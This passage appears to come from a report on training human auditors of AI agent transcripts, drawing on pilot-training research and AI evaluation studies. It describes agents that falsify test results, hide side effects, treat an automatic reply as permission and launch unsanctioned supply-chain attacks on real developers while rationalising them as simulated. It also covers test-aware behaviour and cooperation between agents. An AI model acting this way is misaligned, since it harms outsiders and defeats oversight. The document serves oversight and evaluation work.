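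### The same failures practised in two ways

Dutch researchers tested these ideas in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. When one engine fails, the other turns the plane and rolls it to one side. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the wing controls, but below about 80 knots they are too weak to overcome the uneven thrust. The pilot therefore has to stay above that speed or reduce power on the working engine, and adding power makes the roll worse.

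Each pilot flew 14 short runs in about half an hour, ten with an engine failure and four with a rudder failure. Ten pilots practised predictably. They knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and they flew runs of the same type in a row, mostly as exact repeats. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and the researchers explained the problem after the first run of each pair. Their runs switched between types of failure, and details such as the wind and the timing of the failure varied. These pilots took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by practice results would have preferred the predictable one.

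The main test began as an ordinary take-off from a different airport. The right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, the left engine faltered for three seconds, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with engine and rudder failures separately but had not practised landing with uneven thrust.

| | Predictable practice | Varied, unpredictable practice |
|---|---|---|
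| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |

The difference in landings is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), although with so few pilots the true advantage could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points. Three pilots from the predictable group lost control of the roll and added power, which made the roll worse. The varied group seems to have better understood why the plane was rolling, and also rated the failures as easier to understand.

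However, they did not identify the engine failure any sooner, and noticing failures is most of an auditor's job. The result is therefore better evidence that varied practice would help an auditor interpret an odd entry in a transcript than that it would help her notice one.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the mixing, the changing details or the lack of warning contributed most to the advantage. They also tested the pilots straight after the practice and did not measure how long the advantage lasted. Three pilots in the varied group had lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

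### A failure that neither group had practised

Before the main test, both groups faced a failure unrelated to engines or rudders. From lift-off, the airspeed display fell further below the true speed by one knot every second. A pilot could discover the fault by checking whether the apparent loss of speed fitted the plane's angle, rate of climb and the feel of the controls.

The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Each average covers only nine pilots, and the varied group's average leaves out one pilot who never identified the fault. The figures are compatible with varied practice making pilots anything from about 50 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower, so a modest benefit is possible.

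The experiment gives strong evidence that varied practice helps people apply a principle they have practised, but no clear evidence that it prepares them for a failure based on a different one. It doesn't show that variety helps only with related failures, because the two tests measured different things. The researchers counted successful landings for related failures and timed the diagnosis for the unrelated one, and the varied group was not clearly faster at diagnosis in either test. They also included the unrelated failure, a faulty display, mainly to check that the two groups were similar to begin with, and results from one unrelated failure are weak evidence about others.

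### Fifty versions of one failure

An instructor using a generator will find it much easier to vary a known kind of failure than to add a new kind. Suppose the generator writes fifty transcripts in which an agent falsifies a test result. In one, the agent reports that 214 tests passed when the log shows 209. In another, it reports the result of a test it never ran. The companies, the software and the excuses all differ, but a trainee can catch every case by checking each result in the agent's report against the log. After fifty cases, she will probably do this well even with software she has never seen.

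She then audits an agent that a hospital asked to speed up its appointment system. The agent correctly reports that all 214 tests passed, but it leaves out that it sped up the system by turning off the encryption of patient records. None of the tests check for encryption. She passes the transcript because every result she looks up is in the log.

To catch this failure, she would have to start with the log, look for anything the hospital would want to know, and then check whether the report mentions it. A single example of an omitted fact could at least show her that this second check is necessary, which a fifty-first falsified result would not do. She would also need varied examples of omission, because the missing fact might be a side effect in one transcript and a failed attempt in another.

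For training purposes, two failures are of the same kind if the same check finds both, so fifty transcripts can look very different and still contain only one kind of failure. They may also vary less than they seem to, since models tend to return to the same ideas. If the falsified figure always appears in the agent's closing summary, changing the company's name does nothing to prepare a trainee for one that appears halfway through. The Dutch researchers varied conditions that affected how the plane had to be flown, such as the wind. An instructor could similarly specify where the false result appears and how the agent explains it.

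People designed the variations in all of these pilot experiments. A model could write far more of them and tailor them to each trainee's weaknesses. In a related field, *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) proposes a framework that combines detection with personalised training. A trainee who keeps missing falsified results in long logs would benefit from extra cases of that kind. But if she also misses omissions, the practice won't reveal it unless some cases contain them.

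### Where the idea of a typical failure comes from

Variety also affects what a trainee learns to see as typical. People recognise a robin as a bird more readily than a penguin, because a robin is closer to their idea of a typical bird. Clewley and Nixon tested whether 118 pilots from a European short-haul airline also judge emergencies by how typical they seem. On a scale from 1 to 9 for how typical a fuel problem was, the pilots rated a slight imbalance between the tanks 6.5 and a fuel leak only 1.9.

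Seventy of the pilots also named their main source of knowledge about fuel problems and about unstable approaches, in which a plane comes in to land too fast, for example, or with too little engine power:

| Main source of knowledge | Fuel problems | Unstable approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 46% | 18% |
| Everyday flying | 6% | 59% |
| Classroom | 25% | 13% |
| Manuals | 23% | 10% |

Pilots seldom meet fuel problems in the air, so their ideas about them come mostly from training. Auditors are likely to depend on training even more, because real failures are scarce. If nearly every misbehaving agent in the practice set falsifies a result, the trainee will come to think of falsified results as the typical form of misbehavior, and an agent that leaves something out may not strike her as misbehaving.

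Everyday work is only a partial remedy, because it too consists mostly of typical cases. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines crew with more than 26,000 flying hours between them did not recognise an unstable approach in time and hit a sea wall at San Francisco. Clewley and Nixon recommend teaching the less typical forms of an emergency explicitly instead of hoping that pilots will pick them up. Their evidence is indirect, because the pilots they studied judged for themselves where their knowledge came from, and the study did not measure whether they were slower to recognise the less typical events.

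The mix of events in a practice set can also differ greatly from the mix in real life. Pilots regularly rehearse an engine failure during take-off in the simulator. Patrick Veillette, a retired pilot, searched a NASA database of safety reports for cases in which business jets had abandoned a take-off at high speed. Engine trouble was the cause in only 2 of 175 cases. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, where Veillette describes the search, a burst tyre is about four times as likely as an engine failure. Boeing engineers who analysed another 69 abandoned take-offs found that the crew had misjudged the cause in more than half.

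Reporting to the NASA database is voluntary, so its figures are not true rates. A rare emergency can also deserve a lot of practice if it is dangerous enough. But pilots whose only simulator emergencies were engine failures may mistake any jolt on the runway for an engine failure. An instructor can compare the mix of practice cases with operating records, as discussed in the next section.

### How much to mix, and when

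More mixing is not always better. In *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability in the training* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022), 76 volunteers played a computer game in which they flew a spaceship and disarmed mines. Each of the three types of mine required a different sequence of keys. All the players practised the three sequences equally often, but one group learned them in separate blocks, another mixed them from the start, and a third started with blocks and then mixed them.

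When the test mixed the three types of mine, the players who had learned in blocks made more errors on the first key press of a sequence. They had practised carrying out each sequence but had never had to choose between them. The result reversed when a new type of mine required a shortened version of a familiar sequence. The players who had practised with mixtures from the start then made the most errors, significantly more than those who had learned in blocks.

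This second result is fragile. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that an extra mine used in training may have accidentally prepared the block group better for the new one. Nearly everyone eventually disarmed the new mine, and a week later the groups no longer differed. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that mixing familiar problems automatically prepares people for new ones.

The researchers suggest starting with repetition and adding variety later, mainly for situations that are easy to confuse, need very specific responses, or depend on information people often overlook. An auditing instructor could apply this by pairing a transcript that contains a falsified result with one in which an agent honestly corrects an earlier mistake. Both contain two conflicting figures, so the trainee has to learn what separates them.

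How a practice case begins may also matter. In *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2022), 40 pilots practised stalls. Half started from a frozen simulator at the moment they had to act, and the others flew the plane into the stall themselves. The second group tended to be better at telling real stalls from false ones, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they felt more time pressure when a later stall surprised them. If the same tendency holds for auditors, trainees who see only the page with the fault on it may learn less about the signs that lead up to it.

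### Practising for surprise itself

Training can't cover every emergency, and Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and more individual as automation improves. Some aviation researchers have therefore tried to teach a way of responding to surprise that doesn't depend on the type of failure. Field, Boland and colleagues, in *Startle Effect Management*, developed one such technique and tested it with pilots. According to *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, a summary by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, the trained pilots were better at collecting information and assessing the situation after an unexpected event. Coaching in both the classroom and the simulator worked significantly better than classroom coaching alone.

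A technique like this would solve only part of the problem for auditors. A pilot in trouble usually knows that something is wrong. In the 2018 experiment, all 20 pilots noticed that the plane was becoming hard to control, even those who never named the cause. An omission in an agent's report gives no such warning, so an auditor who misses it will not be surprised.

Auditors also work under less pressure than pilots. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of Unexpected Event Urgency and Flight Scenario Familiarity on Pilot Trainees* that urgent surprises clearly impaired trainee pilots' flying, but less urgent ones had little effect. An auditor who reads a transcript weeks after the event has time to think, so learning to stay calm would probably help her little.

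A general method for auditors would have to apply to every transcript, including those where nothing seems odd. For example, an auditor could read the log before opening the agent's report and write down what an honest report should mention. In the hospital case, that list might well have included the encryption. This habit could expose many kinds of omissions, but it would still depend on the auditor recognising which facts matter, and she may have learned that from the same generator.

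## Building a curriculum from sources the model does not control

An instructor can use a model to write hundreds of practice cases while people decide what counts as a failure. People first choose the kinds of failure, using incident records and other outside sources. A model then writes many cases of each kind, and a different model or a person checks them. Finally, people settle the answer key. People do the first and last steps because a model could omit kinds of failure in the first and give wrong verdicts in the last.

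### What to leave to the model

Researchers at AISI divided the work in much this way in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents would attack outsiders' software during security exercises. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. The researchers took this kind of failure from recent incidents, including AISI's own in July. They told a model which situations tend to bring out such attacks and which tools and networks an agent would find there, and had it write 100 scenarios. Models also graded the results, but researchers refined the grading instructions and people reviewed the grades.

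The model wrote only the situations. The behaviour came from real agents working on simulated systems, so it could include things the model had not come up with. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated the reply as permission. The researchers had built the scenarios to study attacks, but an instructor could now add "takes an automatic reply for approval" to the list of failures.

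The outside source can be a list of ordinary activities rather than known failures. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias beyond the usual settings, such as hiring and criminal justice. They took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how Americans spend their days, and had GPT-5.4 write a decision about each one. Agents playing people of different races, genders or political views then made the decision. The researchers found 506 cases where the groups' choices differed significantly, spread over all 17 of the survey's categories. One was about whether to stop at a visitors' tent at a fishing tournament. The researchers kept only cases with a difference and let the model try again after failures, so the number does not measure how common bias is. It does show that a model can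 find many cases of bias when someone else chooses the settings. An auditing instructor could work through a list of occupations, or of every tool an agent can use, in the same way.

Alexander and colleagues also had a good way to check for giveaways. Two researchers each read the situation and the two options and tried to guess whether the case tested race, gender or politics. The team reviewed 40 cases for such clues and threw out 26. An instructor could run the same kind of blind test on practice transcripts by showing a colleague only the opening of each and asking for a verdict.

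Expanding a case can also change more than the instructor intended. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, when they used models to write CVs for testing hiring software. Their system writes a CV with no sign of the applicant's identity, then adds one sign, such as age or a disability, with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. Writing a clean transcript and then adding a fault without changing anything else would produce similar pairs for auditors. Such pairs are better for teaching a distinction than for practising the search for faults, because inserted faults often lack the build-up that precedes natural ones.

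A model has already helped choose the topics for some courses. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) offers Australian organisations three one-hour exercises, about a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate and a grant application with false citations. The centre discloses that AI helped generate the concepts. All three problems are well known, and none involves an agent that exceeds its authority. The exercises are for discussion and have no single right answer, so they can't teach a wrong verdict. But the facilitator needs no expertise and is told not to change the core scenario, so facilitators probably won't add missing topics.

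### Where the list of failures can come from

Nobody has compared the possible sources on the same AI systems, so the entries in this table are judgements:

| Source | Independence from the generator | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High if people or security alarms found the failure, lower if a model did | Low to read, high to investigate | Failures nobody detected |
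| User complaints | High | Low to collect, moderate to sort | Harm that users can't see or regard as normal |
| Outside red teams | Fairly high, lower if they rely on AI tools | High | Failures that arise in ordinary work without an attacker |
| Domain experts | High, unless they start from a model's draft | High | Failures peculiar to AI systems |
| Other model families | Low to moderate | Very low | Failures that most models overlook |
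| Cases written before seeing the model's suggestions | High at first, lower as authors use AI for other work | Moderate | Anything the authors have never met or imagined |

The independence of an incident report depends on how the incident was discovered. In UK AISI's July test, security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, so the discovery didn't depend on a model recognising misconduct. Anthropic's first search for incidents was less independent because it relied on an AI agent to save time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents, but the agent's search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for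 METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. A course based on the company's records would have omitted that incident for about seven months.

Users complain only about behaviour they think is wrong. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of the study's cases most deserved review. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another thought it realistic. A stereotype that most users share may therefore produce no complaints. Complaints are still worth collecting, because participants also found reasons to examine cases an expert might have dismissed as trivial, including the one about the fishing tournament.

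People who write cases should finish their own list before they open the model's. An expert who has just read twenty suggestions about rewritten tests will probably think of another one about rewritten tests. Writing their own list first takes no extra work, and it makes comparing the two lists more informative.

### How airlines keep their list up to date

Airlines have the most developed system for choosing practice cases from records. For decades, pilots' regular simulator sessions repeated emergencies typical of the early jets. Evidence-based training replaces that fixed list with topics drawn from operating data. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, set out the method in its *Manual of Evidence-Based Training (Doc 9995)* (2013). A new edition replaced the manual in 2026. Countries decide whether to adopt the method.

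The original analysis combined about 3 million flight data records, more than 9,000 observations of ordinary flights, over 1,000 pilot surveys and several thousand reports. These sources have different gaps. Accident reports are written only when something has gone badly wrong. Flight recorders also cover uneventful flights, but they record only what their sensors measure. A cockpit observer can note a slip that the crew corrected and would never have reported.

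AI companies already have incident reports and automatic logs. The equivalent of the cockpit observer would be an experienced auditor who regularly reads a random sample of transcripts, including those that no monitor flagged. This method is slow and will almost never catch a failure that happens once in millions of transcripts, but it can reveal common failures that nobody has thought to search for.

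The list also needs revision. Between 2018 and 2021, a group convened by IATA, the airlines' trade association, compared the curriculum with data from 2010 to 2020. IATA's *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)* largely confirmed the original priorities but recommended several changes, including more frequent practice with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, for pilots of the newest generation of jets. It also recommended making surprise a principle for designing the whole course instead of keeping it as a separate topic, which fits the finding that pilots handle familiar emergencies worse when they are not expecting them.

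Even this system relies on judgement where data are scarce. The first report lacked data on the newest jets. The 2021 review had plenty of data on those jets, but too little on turboprops to recommend any changes for them. Auditors will face the same difficulty with every new AI model, because the model they most need to check has the shortest record. A three-year review would also be too slow for AI, where several generations of models can appear in that time.

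The members of the airline review were also not neutral judges of the method, because they came from airlines and training organisations that already used it. And a curriculum may match the record of threats and errors without making pilots fly any better. IATA's comparison supports the choice of topics, which is the part an auditing course would borrow.

### How AISI's July test could become a lesson

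In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. They produced most of what an instructor would need, although they were not trying to train auditors and nobody has tested a lesson based on their work.

The researchers began by recreating the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the agent's summary, let the model continue with simulated tools and watched what it did. They first had to correct the original wording, because the agent had used terms such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. An instructor who gave trainees the uncorrected summary as background would pass on this central error before the exercise began.

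The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications, all suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Trainees could work through the same series, from weak to overwhelming evidence, and decide when the agent should have stopped.

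In separate runs, the researchers asked the model about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked when they said that doing so would cause real harm, though the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question. An auditor who interviews an agent about its limits may therefore get correct answers that reveal little about what the agent will do.

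The most useful teaching material is probably a catalogue of 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers explained what was wrong with each. These are four of them:

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | Many human developers use such assistants |
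| The exercise must have a solution, and this is the only route left | It assumes that the attack was part of the exercise |
| The maintainer is not on the list of forbidden targets | Nobody would think of listing an unrelated stranger |
| The clocks show 2026 | It was 2026 |

In the trainee's password case, the model accepted an excuse of this kind and marked her wrong for rejecting it. With the catalogue, an instructor could name the excuse for her and explain why it fails. All the invalid arguments the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that let the agent carry on, and that pattern is also worth teaching.

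The researchers also ran eight models through the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 never tried, but its reasoning showed that practical obstacles had stopped it more often than concern about harm or the rules. Mythos 5 also gave up in some runs because it could not create an account. A trainee who marks such a transcript "clean" because nothing happened has missed a failure. A transcript in which the agent stops because the target is out of bounds would make a good comparison.

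Claude Opus 5 still had a large role in this work, since it simulated the scenarios, classified the results and was one of the models tested. People had compiled the list of 15 bad arguments, but the counts would miss a sixteenth that neither they nor Opus 5 recognised. Realism was also a problem, as GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked less but suspected more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models' behaviour had really improved. An instructor who uses these transcripts should mark them as simulated.

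Expanding on one kind of failure can also leave out others. In July one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI scored the 100 scenarios by five stages of an attack, from researching a target to delivering the code, and none of these stages covers cooperation between agents. A course built only from the scenarios could easily omit such cooperation, so the instructor should take the list of failures from the original incident report.

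Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions, and AISI has given METR access for an independent review. If the investigators disagree about a case, the instructor can use it for discussion and leave it out of the graded set.

### What red teams teach

Armies taught people to challenge their own side's plans long before anyone audited AI agents. The US Army opened a school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Its handbook includes exercises in which everyone writes down their ideas before anyone speaks, so that the group doesn't just follow the first or most senior speaker. In another exercise, the group imagines that the plan has already failed and works out why. An audit team could do both before reading a generator's suggestions.

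In a 2015 book on red teams, the political scientist Micah Zenko argued that they should stand outside the group they examine, know the organisation well enough to be useful, and have a superior who is willing to hear bad news. For a training programme, this suggests that the person who approves the list of failures should not report to the team that builds the generator or the audited model. Zenko's advice is professional judgement drawn from interviews and case histories, not from trials that compared different arrangements.

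In 2024 OpenAI published an account of how it recruits outside experts in different fields and turns their findings into repeatable automated tests. A good curriculum divides the work in much the same way. In 2025 Microsoft's red team reviewed its tests of more than 100 products and concluded that automation helps broaden the testing but that human judgement remains essential. Neither account reports a test of which kind of training makes a better auditor.

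Studies disagree on whether people or automated attacks succeed more often against AI systems. In a 2025 study, Mulla and colleagues analysed more than 214,000 attempts to solve 30 challenges in attacking AI systems. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. But in a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, people broke through defences in more than 70 per cent of cases by talking to the model over several turns, while automated attacks with a single message had succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The longer conversations may explain much of that advantage.

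Both studies mainly counted successes. To choose between human red-teamers and automation as a source of failure types, an instructor would need to know which faults each found that the other missed. If they find the same faults, adding human red-teamers increases the expense without adding new faults to the list.

### Writing with one model and checking with another

Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one model family to write test CVs and another to score them. If the same family does both, it may favour its own style, and a tester could mistake this preference for a property of the hiring software. They suggest the separation as a precaution and do not test how much it helps. Judge models do favour models that make similar mistakes. But models from different companies also share errors, so a second family is a much better check on style and slips than on verdicts.

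It makes sense to give the checking model narrow questions, such as whether the intended fault is present and whether the figures in the report match the log. If it also flags a verdict as wrong, a person should decide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong. The checker flags 100 keys, including 30 of the wrong ones, and people settle all 100 correctly. The 900 unflagged keys still include 20 wrong ones, which are the errors that both models share.

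Reading a random tenth of those 900 would turn up two errors on average, with about a one in eight chance of finding none. Sampling by kind of failure works better if the errors cluster. If all 20 are among 40 cases in which an agent assumes it is in a simulation, reading just ten of those cases would turn up about five errors. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the key.

### Training auditors differently

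An organisation can also give its auditors different courses, so that they do not all share the same gap. In the railway software experiment, students who had learned to read code missed quite different faults from students who had learned to test it.

Suppose half of all failures are false reports and half are unauthorised actions. Auditors from one course miss 20 per cent of the false reports and 60 per cent of the unauthorised actions, and auditors from another course have the reverse rates. Every auditor therefore misses 40 per cent of failures overall. If two auditors from the same course read each transcript, and their misses are independent within each type of failure, both will miss 20 per cent of failures. Pairing auditors from different courses reduces this to 12 per cent without improving either auditor.

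Teaching everyone both subjects would be better still. If each person then missed only 20 per cent of each kind of failure, the pair would miss only 4 per cent. Varied training therefore makes most sense when there is too little time to teach everyone everything, or when nobody knows what the courses leave out. It also requires two people to read the same transcript, which doubles the amount of reading. If each transcript gets only one reader, different courses only change which failures each reader misses.

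The courses have to use different sources, because two sets of cases from one generator will probably omit the same kinds of failure, even if one set is about banks and the other about hospitals. One group might learn from incident reports and start each audit with the log, while another learns from cases written by domain experts and starts with the customer's request. The auditors should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. This design is a reasonable inference from the software experiments, but nobody has tried it with auditors of AI agents.

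### Drills with deliberately wrong advice

Many auditors will work with an AI assistant that suggests a verdict. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing such users by secretly putting mistakes into the advice. Users pass if they reject the mistake. If they accept it, they get a warning, or further training if it keeps happening. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to use and whether the drill is safe, and afterwards checks that the false advice has done no damage. Where wrong advice could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, the drill should be run only in a separate training environment.

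In their example, a doctor uses AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. The system blocks that draft if the doctor tries to send it. In an audit, the assistant could call a transcript clean even though investigators have already found a failure in it.

Drills for auditors should reuse wrong verdicts that the assistant has actually given and that people later corrected. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing the model to mislead the user, and show GPT-4o mini giving a convincing wrong diagnosis on request. But a model told to make a mistake will choose one it can detect, so an auditor could pass every such drill and still accept the errors the model makes without detecting them.

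An auditor who fails a drill by accepting a wrong "clean" verdict may have trusted the assistant too much, or she may never have learned to see the fault. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. If the auditor misses the same kind of fault without advice, a warning about trusting AI won't help her.

Rare drills also provide little information about any one person. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills a year. If she missed 3, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 57 per cent. An organisation could pool results across a team, or run more drills and accept that people will start to look out for them.

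People may also overreact and begin to reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues recommend a conversation after each drill to prevent this, but an organisation should also count how often people reject correct advice. They sketched a trial with at least 150 medical students that could detect both problems, but reported no results. The drills resemble fake phishing emails, and the training that followed those emails had only a small effect, so expectations should be modest. For now, there is better evidence that drills can measure reliance than that they can reduce it.

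### Human blind spots and the cost of outside sources

People also leave gaps in training, as they did in the simulator course for Three Mile Island and the wake exercise that preceded the crash of Flight 587. Replacing the model's list with a human one could therefore exchange one set of omissions for another. The argument for outside sources is that they are less likely to have the same gaps as the audited model. Some evidence from software supports this, as programs written by people often failed on different inputs from those written by models.

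Curriculum designers should therefore still consider the model's suggestions. One workable rule is that any source can add a kind of failure to the list, but only people can remove one, and they must give a written reason. The model's suggestions could then remind an expert of a failure she had forgotten, but the model could not remove one it failed to detect. The advantage of human sources may also shrink over time, because an expert who uses the same model every day for her own work may come to adopt its criteria for what counts as a failure.

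The divided scheme takes human time, but most of that time goes to a small part of the work. As an invented example, suppose an expert needs three hours to write a good practice case, so that 200 cases take 600 hours. In the divided scheme, people might spend 40 hours compiling the list of failures, 20 hours agreeing on rules for the verdicts and 15 minutes checking each case, or 110 hours in all. Difficult cases would take longer to check. Letting one model do everything would take even less human time, and may be good enough for a low-risk chatbot.

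Small organisations could share the expense, as airlines do when they pool their data. An institute could publish a common list of failures with verdicts that investigators have agreed on. But auditors who all train from the same list will have the same gaps, so each organisation should add cases from its own complaints and incidents.

Speed is the harder problem, because careful verdicts take time. Anthropic described its first three incidents on 30 July and published its much harsher assessment on 9 September. Waiting for the second account would have kept the incidents out of a course for six weeks, but using the first would have meant teaching an excuse. In the meantime, an instructor could have shown trainees the transcript, told them the verdict was unsettled and asked them to debate it.

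## How to test whether blind spots were passed on

Even an organisation that builds its course carefully needs to test whether its auditors have picked up the model's blind spots. Higher scores on test cases from the same model can't show this, because those cases have the same gaps and wrong verdicts as the practice scenarios.

### Tests that hide the gap

People can build such a gap into a test without meaning to. In *Recognition of Genetic Conditions After Learning With Images*, Waikel, Othman and colleagues (2024) compared ways of teaching junior paediatricians to recognise Kabuki and Noonan syndromes, two genetic conditions, from photographs of faces. To make sure the images were accurate, they checked that the face-analysis program Face2Gene classified each one correctly, so the test could not include faces that the program gets wrong. The check was sensible for their purposes, but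 an organisation that kept only the test transcripts its monitor judged correctly would throw out the monitor's mistakes, which are the cases it most needs.

An average score can also conceal a gap. Tabuchi, Nakajima and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative educational effectiveness of AI generated images and traditional lectures*, taught 55 students to tell a chalazion, a harmless lump in the eyelid, from sebaceous carcinoma, a rare cancer that looks similar. They randomly assigned the students to practise on AI-generated images or watch a video lecture. Both groups did better on a 50-image quiz afterwards, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. The results for individual images were very different:

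| | AI-generated images | Video lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chalazion images with improved accuracy | 25 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Carcinoma images with improved accuracy | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

The lecture group improved on nearly every image of the cancer, so it was not too hard to learn. The generator may have had too few good photographs of the rare cancer to learn from, or the students who practised on the generated images may have become more willing to answer "chalazion", a change in their decision criterion. In either case those students would miss cancers, and the overall score did not show this.

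### Measuring the overlap

Inheritance has occurred if the auditor's misses coincide with the model's more than they did before training, and by more than their separate miss rates would predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour*, developed a suitable measure, called error consistency, to compare people with image-recognition programs. The auditor and the model have to judge exactly the same cases. If the auditor gets a share *a* of them right and the model gets a share *b* right, then

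expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. κ (kappa) is 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the numerator of κ is twice the covariance, the term the shortcut leaves out of the joint-miss formula. The covariance is doubled because every joint miss beyond chance comes with an extra case that both get right.

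In an invented example, an auditor and a model each judge 200 transcripts that contain a failure. The model misses half of them.

| | Before practice | After practice written by the model | After practice written from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the auditor misses | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Joint misses expected by chance | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Actual joint misses | 42 | 45 | 32 |
| Failures both catch | 62 | 85 | 72 |
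| Observed agreement | 52% | 65% | 52% |
| κ | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Both courses cut the auditor's misses by a quarter, so her exam score alone would not distinguish them. But after the model's course, 45 failures get past both checks, more than before she had any practice.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a measure of copying. Suppose the auditor copied the model's result on some share of the cases and judged the rest independently. If the model is right on exactly half the cases, κ equals the share she copied. Researchers can meet this condition by choosing test cases so that the model gets half of them wrong. The auditor in the example behaves as if she copied the model on 30 per cent of the transcripts.

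Cases that are hard for everyone also raise κ, so the test needs a value from before training for comparison. A meaningful result also requires a group of auditors, because κ varies widely from pair to pair. On the visual task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between two people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

A rise in κ does not show whether the course taught something false or merely left something out. With the figures from the joint-miss example, κ rises from 0 before practice to 0.26 if the course leaves out the blind spot and to 0.34 if the course teaches it wrongly. Most of the rise comes from the auditor's progress on familiar failures, which makes blind-spot failures a larger share of her remaining misses. Her hit rate on blind-spot failures distinguishes the two courses better, since it stays at 60 per cent if the blind spot is left out and falls to 50 per cent if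 it is taught wrongly. Researchers should report both κ and this hit rate.

### When errors are few

κ becomes unreliable when either party makes few errors. Suppose the auditor and the model each miss 2 of 20 failures. If they miss different ones, κ is −0.11. If they share one miss it is 0.44, and if they share both it is 1. A single transcript can therefore turn no overlap into what looks like strong inheritance. If the auditor misses nothing, κ is 0 whatever the model does, and if neither misses anything it has no value at all.

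Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true κ of 0.5 and found that the 95 per cent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 cases. They recommend using at least 1,000 cases, hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent and no higher than 90 per cent. No auditor will read 1,000 long transcripts for a test, so researchers would have to combine results from a group of auditors.

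A large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If the model misses 100 of 200 failures and the auditor misses only 20, κ cannot exceed 0.20, even if the model also missed all 20. A reader who saw only κ might conclude that the model's and auditor's errors were mostly unrelated. The raw counts of misses and joint misses should therefore appear next to κ.

### A trial with four groups

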